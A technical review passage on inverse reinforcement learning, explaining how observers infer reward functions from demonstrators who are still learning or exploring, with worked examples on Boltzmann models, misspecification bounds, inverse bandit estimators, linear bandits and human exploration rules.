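Suppose, for illustration, that the liked fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and beta is 2. A learner's first choice is random. It then repeats the action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent, if it got the fruit it likes, and 12 per cent if it got the other. The second choice therefore provides evidence of roughly 7 to 1 about which fruit the learner likes, whatever the value of ε.

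For an expert, the two actions differ in value by 2 · (1 − 2ε), which falls to zero as ε approaches one half. The table gives the average information, in bits, from two choices, where one bit would be enough to answer the question.

| Chance that the fruits are swapped | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.47 |

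In the larger grid, the learner could be more informative than the expert at a beta of 2, but the expert was more informative at a beta of 10. Giles and Chan also generated random environments with three to six states. There, a single trajectory from a learner usually gave the observer less information than one from an expert, but the learner's total over many trajectories was higher, in most cases within the first 30. Their explanation is that an expert repeatedly gives the same very informative evidence about what the best behaviour is, while a learner gives many weaker pieces of evidence, each about whether it liked what just happened.

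Giles and Chan's most extreme test used a small environment with four candidate reward functions that all give a Boltzmann expert exactly the same policy, so watching the expert could not distinguish them. Watching a learner with a beta of 5 for 500 trajectories identified the true function almost with certainty. The practical gain is less clear. Giles and Chan built the four functions by moving reward between steps in a way that leaves every decision unchanged, so all four rank the possible policies in that environment identically. Telling them apart would help only someone who wanted to use the reward function elsewhere, for example where actions have different effects.

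### These demonstrators never look for information

Giles and Chan's learners explore only because the Boltzmann formula makes their choices random, and they never pick an action because it is untried. The grid results therefore measure the error from ignoring learning, and the error from ignoring directed exploration could be quite different.

In the fruit example, the better observer could fail too. Suppose the demonstrator follows the upper-confidence-bound rule, so its second choice is always the action it hasn't tried, whichever fruit it got first. An observer who expects a Boltzmann learner would see the switch and become 88 per cent sure that the demonstrator disliked the first fruit. Since the first choice was random, this conclusion is right half the time.

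The good results with a wrong λ don't show how large the errors would be with a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions. Changing λ alters how a demonstrator learns from outcomes, but every demonstrator in that test chose actions in the same way.

### The cost of a bias and the cost of ignoring it

Chan and colleagues asked how much of the difficulty of inferring what biased people want comes from the bias itself and how much from the observer's ignorance of it. They simulated each bias by changing one part of the equation that computes action values. A short-sighted person plans only a few steps ahead. An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Others overestimate their control over events, feel losses more than gains, or judge an experience by its best moment. They then compared an observer who knew the bias with one who used the Boltzmann model.

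Each observer's score was its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward function. The random environments had 64 candidate reward functions, so an observer who ignored the behaviour and kept equal odds would score 4.16. An observer who gave the truth one chance in a thousand would score 6.9. Because log loss is so high for confident mistakes, it separates undecided observers from confidently wrong ones, which an average probability doesn't.

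The accuracy of inference depended far more on knowing the bias than on which bias it was. With the right model, every bias except the one about losses and gains had some setting at which the biased person revealed more about their reward than a perfectly rational one. With the Boltzmann model, inference was so much worse that ignoring the behaviour could be better.

A driving simulation shows how a driver's bias can help an observer infer the driver's reward function. A car has to merge into a lane, and the observer has four candidate reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way whatever they care about, so the observer's log loss is 1.383, almost the 1.386 of a pure guess. Drivers who plan only three steps ahead merge normally if they care little about speed, but try to overtake by leaving the road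 if they care a lot. Their behaviour lowers the log loss to 0.690, about what the observer would score after ruling out two of the four candidates.

The same short-sightedness misleads an observer who doesn't know about it. In a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one far away, someone who plans only a few steps ahead goes to the nearby reward because they haven't seen the other. A Boltzmann observer concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. Unlike a diner who tries an unfamiliar dish, the short-sighted person never finds out about the larger reward. Chan and colleagues' simulated people learned nothing during the observations, so the results don't measure exploration.

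They do agree with Giles and Chan on approximate models. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness (planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply) did better than one who ignored short-sightedness. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem, because Lawrence Chan worked on both papers, both use a 5-by-5 grid adapted from the same test environment, and all their demonstrators are simulated.

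### Which mismatches an observer can tolerate

Simulations cover only the cases that someone chose to run. Skalse and Abate tried to work out in general which wrong models still lead to the right reward function. In their 2023 paper, a *behavioural model* is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Call the observer's model f and the demonstrator's real one g. The demonstrator has the reward function R and follows the policy g(R). The observer looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under its own model:

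f(R′) = g(R)

The observer's model is *robust* to this mismatch if every R′ that satisfies the equation is equivalent to R. The definition also requires f to work when there is no mismatch, and to be able to produce any policy that g produces, since otherwise the observer could see behaviour that its model rules out.

"Equivalent" can mean two things. Under the weaker standard, R′ and R have the same optimal policies. Under the stricter one, they rank all policies in the same order, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate proved the following for the three common models:

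| Observer's assumption | Gets the optimal policies right if | Gets the full ranking right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | there is no mismatch at all | no guarantee, even without a mismatch |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | the demonstrator's most likely actions in every state are exactly the optimal ones | the only mistake is in beta |
| Demonstrator who maximises causal entropy | no simple condition | the only mistake is in the weight on randomness |

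An example with three fruits shows how the two standards differ. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries, but picks apples 60 per cent of the time, cherries 30 per cent and bananas 10 per cent. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that apples are best but wrongly infers that cherries are better than bananas, so it will bring cherries instead of bananas when the apples run out.

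The theorem that the model is robust to any wrong beta assumes unlimited data and concerns only the order of policies, which rescaling the rewards doesn't change. It is therefore compatible with the evidence that a badly chosen beta harms the observer's confidence when records are short.

Testing whether two reward functions are equivalent doesn't distinguish a tiny error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance between reward functions. They first remove everything that has no effect on the ranking of policies, such as a constant added to every reward. They then scale both functions to length one and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 if one of them is indifferent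 between all policies and the other isn't. If three options have equally spaced rewards, swapping the rewards of the second and third also gives 0.5.

### Whether an exploring demonstrator is within the limits

In all of these theorems, the demonstrator follows one fixed policy, unlike an exploring demonstrator. Skalse and Abate don't discuss exploration, but there are two reasonable ways to extend their results to it.

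One approach is to look at the learner's whole record. A Boltzmann observer ignores the order of actions, so it in effect treats the learner's overall action frequencies in each state as a fixed policy. It will find the right optimal behaviour if the learner took the optimal action most often in *every* state. A learner who repeatedly faces the same few options will usually meet this condition eventually, but it is much harder to meet in a larger environment. A learner who finds a good route early and sticks to it may visit most other states only once or twice, while still guessing.

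The stricter standard can be met only by luck, because how often a learner picks its second-best and third-best options depends on how quickly it gave up on each.

The other way is to freeze the learner at one moment. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that the Boltzmann model keeps the error within a chosen distance exactly when the demonstrator acts like a Boltzmann expert whose reward function lies within that distance of the true one. A frozen Boltzmann learner acts like a Boltzmann expert whose reward function is the one implied by the learner's current estimates. The observer therefore recovers the demonstrator's current beliefs about the rewards, and the observer's error is as large as the demonstrator's.

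At the start, the demonstrator's estimates are all equal, so the observer concludes that the demonstrator doesn't care about anything, which is a distance of 0.5 from any reward function that prefers some policies to others. An unlucky first experience can increase the error, because a demonstrator who gets a bad sample of something good will avoid it for a while. If the demonstrator also adds a bonus to untried options, the observer reads the bonus as part of the reward, and the least familiar options seem to be the ones the demonstrator likes most. The error then comes from both the bonus and the demonstrator's ignorance.

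Demonstrators who are still learning how their actions work are harder to accommodate. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about what the demonstrator believes its actions do, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5. Their example is a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands straight ahead or on one of the two diagonals, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives -1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, so a demonstrator who believes the ground is slippery behaves the same under either. If the ground is in fact firm, so that steps always land straight ahead, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left. An observer who assumes the demonstrator knows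 the ground is firm can therefore infer the wrong function.

The same holds for the discount factor. In any reward function for a trip with an optional detour, adding 900 points to the first leg of the detour and subtracting 1,000 from the second changes nothing for someone with a discount factor of 0.9, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. For someone with a discount factor of 0.89, the same change makes the detour 10 points more attractive. This matters for exploration because the value of trying something new depends on how much the future counts. An observer modeling exploration therefore needs a good estimate of the discount factor as well.

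These are worst-case results, and one contrived reward function is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a model may fail their test and still work well for most reward functions. They suggest considering only plausible reward functions, which can remove the counterexamples. In Giles and Chan's grid, rewards could come only from two known squares, so the trick with diagonal steps was impossible. Treating a learner as an expert still failed there, so the theory's most extreme cases aren't needed to explain the errors.

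### Small mismatches and large ones

Skalse and Abate also prove that no behavioural model that varies smoothly with the reward function, including the Boltzmann model, is safe against small changes in the observed policy. Suppose a demonstrator values one option at 10.001 and another at 10. With a beta of 1, it chooses the better one 50.025 per cent of the time, so a tiny change in the observed policy is enough to reverse the observer's conclusion, which their measure counts as the largest possible error. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the demonstrator values the two options almost equally.

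Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found conditions under which small mismatches do only small damage. They also have a bad case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the observer's model but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further assumption about how behaviour depends on reward, they prove a bound:

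average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between the two policies

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the observer's model predicts the demonstrator's actions, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the reward function. If c is well above zero, improving the model steadily improves the inferred reward.

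Exploration violates this assumption because a demonstrator can't respond to an option's true value before trying it. This makes c zero, so the bound puts no limit on the error. The mismatch also isn't small. In the two-dish example, it is about 6 at the first meal and close to zero afterwards, so it averages 0.6 over ten meals and 0.06 over a hundred.

Skalse and Abate also object that the bound requires only one reward function to fit the data best, which is rarely true. They add that it uses ordinary distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny for two functions that rank policies in opposite orders, and they call the assumption about c opaque. Hong and colleagues concede that this assumption fails in some simple navigation problems but report that many natural biases satisfy it.

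### Evidence from people

Among these researchers, only Hong and colleagues used human data. They ran tests in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated biases and with a bias derived from people's demonstrations. In both cases, they report that small mismatches between the observer's model and the demonstrator's behavior didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This is encouraging for observers whose model is nearly right, but it doesn't show how large the errors are when an observer mistakes a learner for an expert.

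In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which consolidates their earlier papers, Skalse and Abate (2024) still describe research on this kind of sensitivity as scarce. They cite evidence that human demonstrations differ detectably from data generated with the standard models, and they point to Chan and colleagues' simulations for the size of the errors this mismatch causes.

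In 2020, Giles and Chan called for experiments with people, and Chan and colleagues explain why such experiments are difficult. To score an observer, the experimenter has to know what the person wants. Asking the person, or inferring it from behaviour, brings back the assumptions that the experiment is supposed to test. Experimenters could avoid part of this problem by paying people to choose among options whose cash payoffs are known to the experimenter but not to the participants, who have to discover them. They could then compare an observer who allows for learning with one who doesn't. This design would suit people who are learning how a task works, but not people who are still finding out their own tastes, because nobody knows those in advance.

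## Recovering rewards from the moment a learner stops exploring

Giles and Chan's observer chose among a short list of candidate reward functions and could work out exactly what rewards the demonstrator would have collected under each. In most bandits the payoffs are random, so an observer that sees only the choices can't reconstruct what the demonstrator received, even if it guesses the average payoffs correctly. Guo and colleagues (first circulated in 2021, published in 2022) call the task of estimating those averages from the choices alone the *inverse bandit problem*. They estimate how much worse an option is from how long the demonstrator takes to give up on it.

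The observer sees only the sequence of arms that one demonstrator chose over T rounds. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. As in the Boltzmann model, adding the same amount to every arm's average payoff leaves a typical learner's choices unchanged, so Guo and colleagues tell the observer the best arm's average payoff, but not which arm is best. Without that information, the observer can still estimate how far each arm's average falls below the best arm's.

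Ranking the arms is much easier than estimating the gaps between their rewards. A low-regret demonstrator usually chooses better arms more often, so the observer can rank the arms by counting how often each one is chosen.

### A demonstrator who drops arms for good

The clearest case is a demonstrator who uses *successive elimination*:

1. It starts with every arm on a list of active arms.
2. In each epoch, it pulls every active arm once and updates that arm's average payoff.
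3. It computes a confidence width, √(2 · log T / m), where m is the number of epochs so far.
4. It drops any arm whose average is at least two widths below the highest average.
5. Once only one arm is left, it pulls that arm for the rest of the run.

The width is a margin for unlucky samples. Each of the two averages could be wrong by about one width, so the demonstrator keeps exploring until they differ by more than two widths.

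Suppose the run has 10,000 rounds, so that log T is 9.21, and the demonstrator drops an arm after 100 epochs. The observer estimates the gap as two widths at that arm's last pull:

2 × √(2 × 9.21 / 100) = 0.86

If the demonstrator had kept the arm for 400 epochs, the estimate would have been 0.43.

This works because the observer knows that the demonstrator dropped the arm at epoch 100 and not at epoch 99. The difference between the two averages was therefore below 0.863 at epoch 99 and at least 0.858 at epoch 100. One new payoff can move each average of 100 payoffs by at most 0.01, so the difference at epoch 100 was between 0.858 and about 0.883. The observer thus knows the difference to within 0.025 without seeing any payoffs. Most of the remaining error comes from the averages, which may differ from the true values.

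The method has a limited range. The demonstrator can't drop an arm in the first 73 epochs, because two widths add up to more than 1, the largest possible gap. With two arms, the run lasts 5,000 epochs, and by the end two widths have shrunk to 0.12. If the true gap is much smaller than that, the demonstrator will probably never drop either arm, and the observer will learn only that the gap is small.

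### A demonstrator who keeps coming back

A demonstrator who uses the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule never drops an arm for good. It adds the same confidence width to each arm's average, but with that arm's own number of pulls in place of m. With two arms, each pull of the better arm, A, shrinks A's width and leaves the width of the other arm, B, unchanged. Eventually B's average plus its width is higher than A's, so the demonstrator tries B. This shrinks B's width, and the demonstrator goes back to A.

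The observer looks for the last pull of B that a later pull of A follows. When the demonstrator chose B, B's total was at least as high as A's. When it next chose A, the order had reversed. Little changed in between, so the two totals must have been almost equal:

average of A − average of B ≈ width of B − width of A

If the demonstrator had pulled B 100 times and A 9,800 times by then, the widths are 0.429 and 0.043, and the estimated gap is 0.39. The demonstrator rarely pulls B by this stage, because the hundredth pull of B shrinks its width by 0.002, and A needs about another thousand pulls before its width shrinks by that much.

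The same number of pulls therefore implies very different gaps under the two rules. The table assumes two arms and 10,000 rounds. For UCB, it also assumes that B was last pulled close to the end of the run.

| Pulls of the worse arm | Gap if the demonstrator uses elimination | Gap if it uses UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

### How precise any estimate can be

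A demonstrator's choices can't contain more information about an arm than its payoffs gave the demonstrator. Guo and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the observer's error. They take arms that pay either 0 or 1, with averages between 0.25 and 0.75, and compare two situations that differ only in the average payoff of one inferior arm. If n is the expected number of times the demonstrator pulls that arm, then in at least one of the two situations the observer's expected error is at least

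(1/16) × 1/√n

The proof chooses the two averages so close together that n payoffs aren't enough to tell them apart reliably. For 100 pulls, they differ by about 0.03. Telling them apart is like using 100 tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads 50 per cent of the time from one that does so 53 per cent of the time. The coins would average 50 and 53 heads, but chance alone typically moves the count by 5. The bound applies to every estimation method and every demonstrator, and would hold even if the observer could see the payoffs.

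The actual number is only 0.006 for 100 pulls, but the rate at which it shrinks matters more, because the errors of the two estimators above shrink almost as fast. Guo and colleagues prove that the estimators' expected error is at most a constant times √(log(n · √K) / n), where K is the number of arms. An observer who saw all the payoffs and averaged them would have an error of order 1/√n. Hiding the payoffs therefore adds little error if the observer knows the demonstrator's algorithm.

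This guarantee needs a fairly long run. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, it covers only gaps of about 0.24 or more. It was also hard to prove, partly because a learner's averages are biased. The demonstrator tends to drop an arm just after a series of unlucky payoffs, so the averages at that moment probably make the arm look somewhat worse than it is.

### What the observer gains, the demonstrator pays for

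With two arms, the demonstrator's regret is the gap multiplied by the number of times it pulled the worse arm. Substituting this into the error of order 1/√n gives

observer's error ≈ √(gap / regret)

Halving the observer's error requires the demonstrator to incur four times the regret, so it is hard to recover the rewards from a demonstrator who learns efficiently.

Small gaps can be estimated with less absolute error than large ones, because the demonstrator takes longer to notice them, but the relative error is roughly the same for all gaps. Under elimination, the number of pulls, n, is about 8 · log T divided by the square of the gap. With T = 10,000 rounds, 1/√n is therefore about 12 per cent of the gap, whatever its size.

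Watching the demonstrator for longer helps very little. Over T rounds, an efficient demonstrator pulls an inferior arm a number of times proportional to log T, so the lower bound falls only as 1/√(log T), as *Learning from a Bandit Learner* points out. Halving the bound requires quadrupling log T, for example by going from 10,000 rounds to 10^16.

The observer's error falls much further when the demonstrator explores more. Guo and colleagues let the demonstrator explore more than it needs to by replacing log T in the widths with (T^α − 1)/α, where α lies between 0 and 1. This expression approaches log T as α approaches 0. With α at 0.25 and 10,000 rounds, it is 36 instead of 9.21. An arm with a gap of 0.86 then stays active for about 391 epochs instead of 100, which raises the regret from 86 to about 336 and roughly halves the observer's error. An experimenter who wanted others to be able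 to learn from a log of choices could deliberately accept the extra regret, but people who are just trying to find a good option have no reason to.

### Why counting pulls is not enough

An observer who doesn't know the algorithm might hope to use only the pull counts. For efficient algorithms, the number of pulls is roughly proportional to log T divided by the square of the gap, which suggests the estimate

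gap = C₀ × √(log T / n)

with one constant C₀ for all arms. Guo and colleagues point out that this estimate is *inconsistent*, meaning that its error doesn't shrink to zero however long the run is. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 and the observer sets C₀ to 1. As the run gets longer, the estimate approaches 0.35 if the demonstrator uses UCB and 0.18 if it uses elimination. More rounds raise log T and n in the same proportion, so the mistake never goes away.

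The problem is the unknown constant, and the counts themselves can be very informative. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, study UCB for a different purpose, which is to show that ordinary confidence intervals are valid for the payoffs it collects. They prove that as the run gets longer, the number of times UCB pulls each arm settles close to a fixed value that depends on the gaps. Rearranging their formula gives

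gap ≈ √(2 · log T) × (1/√n for this arm − 1/√n for the best arm)

This is again the difference between two confidence widths, but computed from the final counts. An observer who knows that the demonstrator uses UCB with exactly these widths can recover the gaps from the counts in a long run. Without knowing the algorithm, the observer is uncertain even about the ratio between two arms' gaps, because the standard bounds on pull counts allow a different constant for each arm.

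### A demonstrator whose exploration reveals nothing

Low regret doesn't guarantee that the choices contain this information. The counterexample is an explore-then-commit demonstrator that chooses at random for about T^(2/3) of its T rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, that is about 464 random choices, few enough for the demonstrator to count as a low-regret learner.

The demonstrator's exploration is useless to the observer. The demonstrator fixed the length of the random phase in advance and ignored the payoffs while choosing, so those 464 choices would have had the same probabilities whatever the arms were worth. When it abandoned a losing arm is equally uninformative, because it abandoned all of them in the same round.

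The final commitment does depend on the payoffs, but it shows only which arm looked best. With two arms, the demonstrator pulls each about 232 times before deciding. It then commits to the better arm about 98 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.1, and practically always if the gap is 0.8. In both cases the observer almost always sees a random phase followed by thousands of pulls of the better arm. An observer with records from many such demonstrators could estimate a small gap from how often they commit to the wrong arm, but one record is not enough.

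The method works only if the size of the gap affects when the demonstrator makes its choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an observer who knows only that the learner's average regret approaches zero can learn the best action but not the full reward function.

### Simulations and battery charging

Guo and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated demonstrators. In the main test, two arms had average payoffs of 1 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the runs lasted from 500 to 5,000 rounds, and α was 0.15 or 0.25. The estimates improved with longer runs and with the larger α. When they plotted squared error against the demonstrator's regret on logarithmic scales, the results for both values of α fell on the same line with a slope close to −1, so doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error, as the theory predicts. In a test with four arms, the arms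 with larger gaps were harder to estimate, as the theory also predicts.

Most of these runs were too short for the theoretical guarantee to apply, and the payoffs weren't confined to the range from 0 to 1, so the estimators apparently work under somewhat looser conditions than the proof requires. But in every run the observer had the demonstrator's exact formula, so the simulations don't show what happens when the observer has the wrong formula.

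The battery test used data from a search for fast-charging protocols that don't wear out a battery too soon. Each arm is a protocol, and its payoff is the number of cycles the battery lasts. An engineer searching for the best protocol leaves a log of which ones they tried. The observer tries to estimate the battery's lifetime under every protocol from this log, without repeating the experiments.

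Average lifetimes ranged from 901 to 962 cycles in one of the two temperature settings and from 573 to 1,208 in the other. With 20 protocols in the setting with the wider range, the estimates improved as the log grew longer. Guo and colleagues also looked at a protocol that performed about equally well in both settings. The observer estimated its lifetime more accurately in the setting with the narrow range, where the demonstrator kept testing the alternatives because the best protocol was only slightly better.

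In this test, Guo and colleagues fitted bell curves to a mix of laboratory measurements and physical simulations, and had a UCB algorithm, rather than an engineer, choose among them. In one version, the runs lasted from 25,000 to 70,000 rounds, which a laboratory could hardly match if every round meant cycling a real battery until it wore out. A similar test on gene data from fruit fly cells had up to 400 arms, each standing for one switched-off gene. The error for the gene they tracked depended very little on the number of arms.

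### When options share features

So far, the demonstrator has learned nothing about one arm from the payoffs of another. That is unrealistic for choices such as films, because a viewer who enjoys one thriller will probably enjoy others. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) extends the inverse problem to *linear bandits*, in which each arm has a list of d features and its average payoff is a weighted sum of them. The observer has to recover the weights.

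Their demonstrator uses *phased elimination*, which works like successive elimination but plans its exploration in blocks. At the start of each phase, it calculates how often to try each remaining option to learn the weights efficiently. At the end, it estimates the weights from that phase's payoffs and drops every option whose predicted payoff is below the best prediction by more than a threshold, which halves each phase.

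The earlier estimators don't work here because the options share features, so the demonstrator may drop one option based on payoffs from others. The observer instead uses the options that the demonstrator drops in the last phase. Their payoffs must all be close to the best option's, so the observer gives them the same estimated payoff, a fixed amount below the best. It then picks d of these options and finds the weights that best fit their estimated payoffs.

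Suppose each film has a score for action and a score for romance, and the best film is worth 1 to the viewer. In the last phase, the demonstrator drops two films, one with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and the other with scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The observer estimates that both are worth 0.95. Solving the two equations gives a weight of 0.68 for each feature. The observer can then predict that a film with scores of 0.2 and 0.3 is worth 0.34, even if the demonstrator dropped it much earlier or never considered it.

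The films must differ enough from each other, because similar films magnify errors in the estimates. Here, an error of 0.01 in one of the two estimates changes the difference between the weights by only 0.025. If the scores had been 0.71 and 0.69 for one film and 0.69 and 0.71 for the other, the same error would have changed that difference by 0.5. Guha and colleagues therefore have the observer choose films that lie in different directions from the best one, and they have to assume that such films exist among the last ones the learner drops.

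Under that assumption, they prove that the error shrinks at the rate

T^(−(ω − 1) / (2ω))

where ω, which is greater than 1, describes how smoothly payoffs fall off around the best option. With ω at 2, the error shrinks as T^(−1/4), so a run 16 times as long halves it. As ω grows, the rate approaches 1/√T, which is also how fast their lower bound of about √(d/T) falls. This is far better than the 1/√(log T) of ordinary bandits. The reason is probably that the assumption provides a fresh supply of slightly inferior options at every phase, so the demonstrator never runs out of close comparisons.

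In simulations, the error fell at close to the best possible rate, roughly as T^−0.41 to T^−0.49. The table shows the distance between the estimated and true weights as a fraction of the length of the true weight vector. An observer who guessed zero for every weight would score 1. The table also includes the demonstrator's own final estimate for comparison.

| Options | Number of features | Observer's error | Demonstrator's error |
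|---|---|---|---|
| Random points on a sphere | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Random points on a sphere | 8 | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| MovieLens films | 2 | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| MovieLens films | 8 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Amazon digital music | 2 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| Amazon digital music | 8 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The observer sometimes estimates the weights more accurately than the demonstrator, even though the demonstrator saw the payoffs. This may be partly because Guha and colleagues tell the observer which option is best and what it is worth, neither of which the demonstrator knows. The demonstrator's final estimate also comes from the last phase alone, when only similar options are left.

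The film and music results come from real ratings but simulated choices. Guha and colleagues derived features and preference weights from 6,000 users' ratings, then simulated a recommender that learns one user's preferences by phased elimination. The observer sees what the recommender suggests and infers what the user likes. An error of 0.29 with only two features is fairly large for an observer who knows the recommender's algorithm exactly. The averages also cover only ten users for each number of features.

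### The observer has to know the algorithm

All these estimators require knowing how the demonstrator chooses. Guo and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable for automated experiments, where people often use a standard algorithm such as UCB. Guha and colleagues call the restriction to a single algorithm a fundamental limitation of their work and note that phased elimination is less popular in practice than other methods for linear bandits.

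If the observer knows the type of algorithm but not the constants in its confidence widths, it can still recover the gaps up to a common scale. Suppose the demonstrator eliminates one arm after 100 epochs and another after 400. The first arm's gap is about twice the second's, whatever constant multiplies the widths. The observer could therefore say that one dish is twice as far below the diner's favourite as another, but not whether either gap is large. The same holds for UCB, where an unknown constant multiplies every difference in widths. An error in T also has a limited effect. An observer who thinks the demonstrator planned for 1,000 rounds when it planned for 10,000 underestimates every gap by 13 per cent.

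Choosing the wrong type of algorithm is far more damaging. If an observer applies the elimination formula to a UCB demonstrator who pulled the worse arm 100 times, it infers a gap of 0.86 instead of the correct 0.39. The opposite mistake is worse because it gives a gap of about zero for every arm, however bad. An elimination demonstrator has pulled every active arm equally often, so when it drops an arm, that arm and the best one have confidence intervals of the same width, and the UCB formula subtracts one width from the other. Giles and Chan found that an observer could often tolerate a mistake about how the demonstrator updates its estimates, but a mistake about how it explores can make the gaps impossible to recover.

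Rewards are even harder to recover from people's choices, because people explore partly at random and nobody knows the exact rule they follow. Guo and colleagues left randomised demonstrators as an open problem. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* addresses this problem with weaker assumptions about the demonstrator's algorithm.

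## Building learning and exploration into the model of the demonstrator

Guo and colleagues' estimators get the size of a preference from the moment a demonstrator switches arms, so each of them fits only one algorithm. A more general correction keeps Bayes' rule and replaces the likelihood. The Boltzmann-rational model computes the probability of an action from the current state and the reward function. For a learner, the observer also needs the history h, meaning everything the demonstrator has done and seen up to that point:

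P(D | R) = P(a₁ | h₁, R) · P(a₂ | h₂, R) · … · P(a_T | h_T, R)

The reward function R can affect these probabilities in two ways. If a diner knows their own tastes, their choices depend directly on R and on their beliefs about the food. If they are still discovering their tastes, R affects their choices only through how much they enjoyed the meals they have already eaten.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, split a model of this kind into two parts. A *recognition policy* turns what the demonstrator observes into an internal state, such as a belief, and a *decision policy* turns that state into an action. Either part can be biased. They also recall a known result that an observer who assumes nothing about how the demonstrator plans can't infer anything useful from behaviour alone. The observer therefore has to assume some rule for learning and some rule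 for exploring. Giles and Chan's observer assumed one of each when it simulated a learner for every candidate reward function.

### Three exploration rules and one short history

Suppose a diner rates meals out of 10. Before eating anything, the diner expects either dish to average 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Ratings of individual meals vary around a dish's average with the same standard deviation. After n meals of a dish, the diner's estimate Q̂ is the average of the n ratings and one extra rating of 5. The uncertainty σ around that estimate is 2/√(n + 1).

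**Softmax on current estimates** is the Boltzmann formula with Q̂ in place of the true value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q̂(a))

**An uncertainty bonus** added to the estimates gives a noisy version of the upper-confidence-bound rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · (Q̂(a) + b · σ(a)))

**Thompson sampling** draws one random value for each option from the demonstrator's current belief about it, and picks the option with the highest draw. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* gives the resulting probability for two options with bell-shaped beliefs. With the beliefs used at full width, it is

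P(stew) = Φ( (Q̂(stew) − Q̂(lasagne)) / √(σ(stew)² + σ(lasagne)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero.

The diner orders lasagne twice, rating it 7 and then 6. The diner then orders stew, rates it 4, and goes back to lasagne. The table gives the probability of ordering stew under each rule, with β = 1 and b = 2.

| Ratings so far | Softmax | Uncertainty bonus | Thompson sampling |
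|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lasagne 7 | 27% | 54% | 34% |
| Lasagne 7, 6 | 27% | 67% | 33% |
| Lasagne 7, 6; stew 4 | 18% | 27% | 21% |
| Each dish 100 times, estimates 6 and 5 | 27% | 27% | under 0.1% |

The estimate for the lasagne is still 6 after the second one, so the softmax prediction doesn't change. The bonus prediction rises because the lasagne has become more familiar and the stew hasn't. After long experience, the Thompson diner almost never orders the worse dish, while the other two still order it about a quarter of the time.

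Four meals provide little evidence about which rule a diner follows, because the whole record has a probability of 8.0 per cent under softmax, 11.1 per cent under the bonus and 8.7 per cent under Thompson sampling.

The difference between the last two rules also depends on the number of dishes on the menu. With two dishes, Thompson sampling is always more likely to pick the one with the higher estimate, but *Dopamine encoding of novelty* notes that this does not always hold with more than two. If the diner is certain that the lasagne is worth 6 and the menu has five untried dishes, each with an estimate of 5 and an uncertainty of 2, the diner picks each untried dish 16.8 per cent of the time and the lasagne 15.8 per cent.

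### Fitting the rules to people

Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, showed that uncertainty affects choices differently under the different families of rule. The formula behind such fits, as *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* sets it out, gives the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2:

P(1) = Φ( w₁ · V + w₂ · RU + w₃ · V / TU )

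V is the difference between the two estimates. RU, the relative uncertainty, is σ(1) − σ(2), and TU, the total uncertainty, is √(σ(1)² + σ(2)²). If w₂ and w₃ are both zero, only the estimates matter, as in softmax. If only w₃ is zero, the formula describes an uncertainty bonus, and if only w₂ is zero, it describes Thompson sampling.

Relative uncertainty moves the point of indifference. On the third Friday, the diner's uncertainty is 2 for the stew and 1.15 for the lasagne, so a diner with a bonus weight of 2 would be indifferent if the lasagne's estimate were 1.7 points higher than the stew's. Total uncertainty changes how steeply choices respond to a difference in value. The Thompson diner chooses a dish with a one-point advantage 67 per cent of the time on the third Friday, and nearly always once both dishes are familiar. An experimenter can vary the two kinds of uncertainty separately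 and see whether the point of indifference or the steepness changes.

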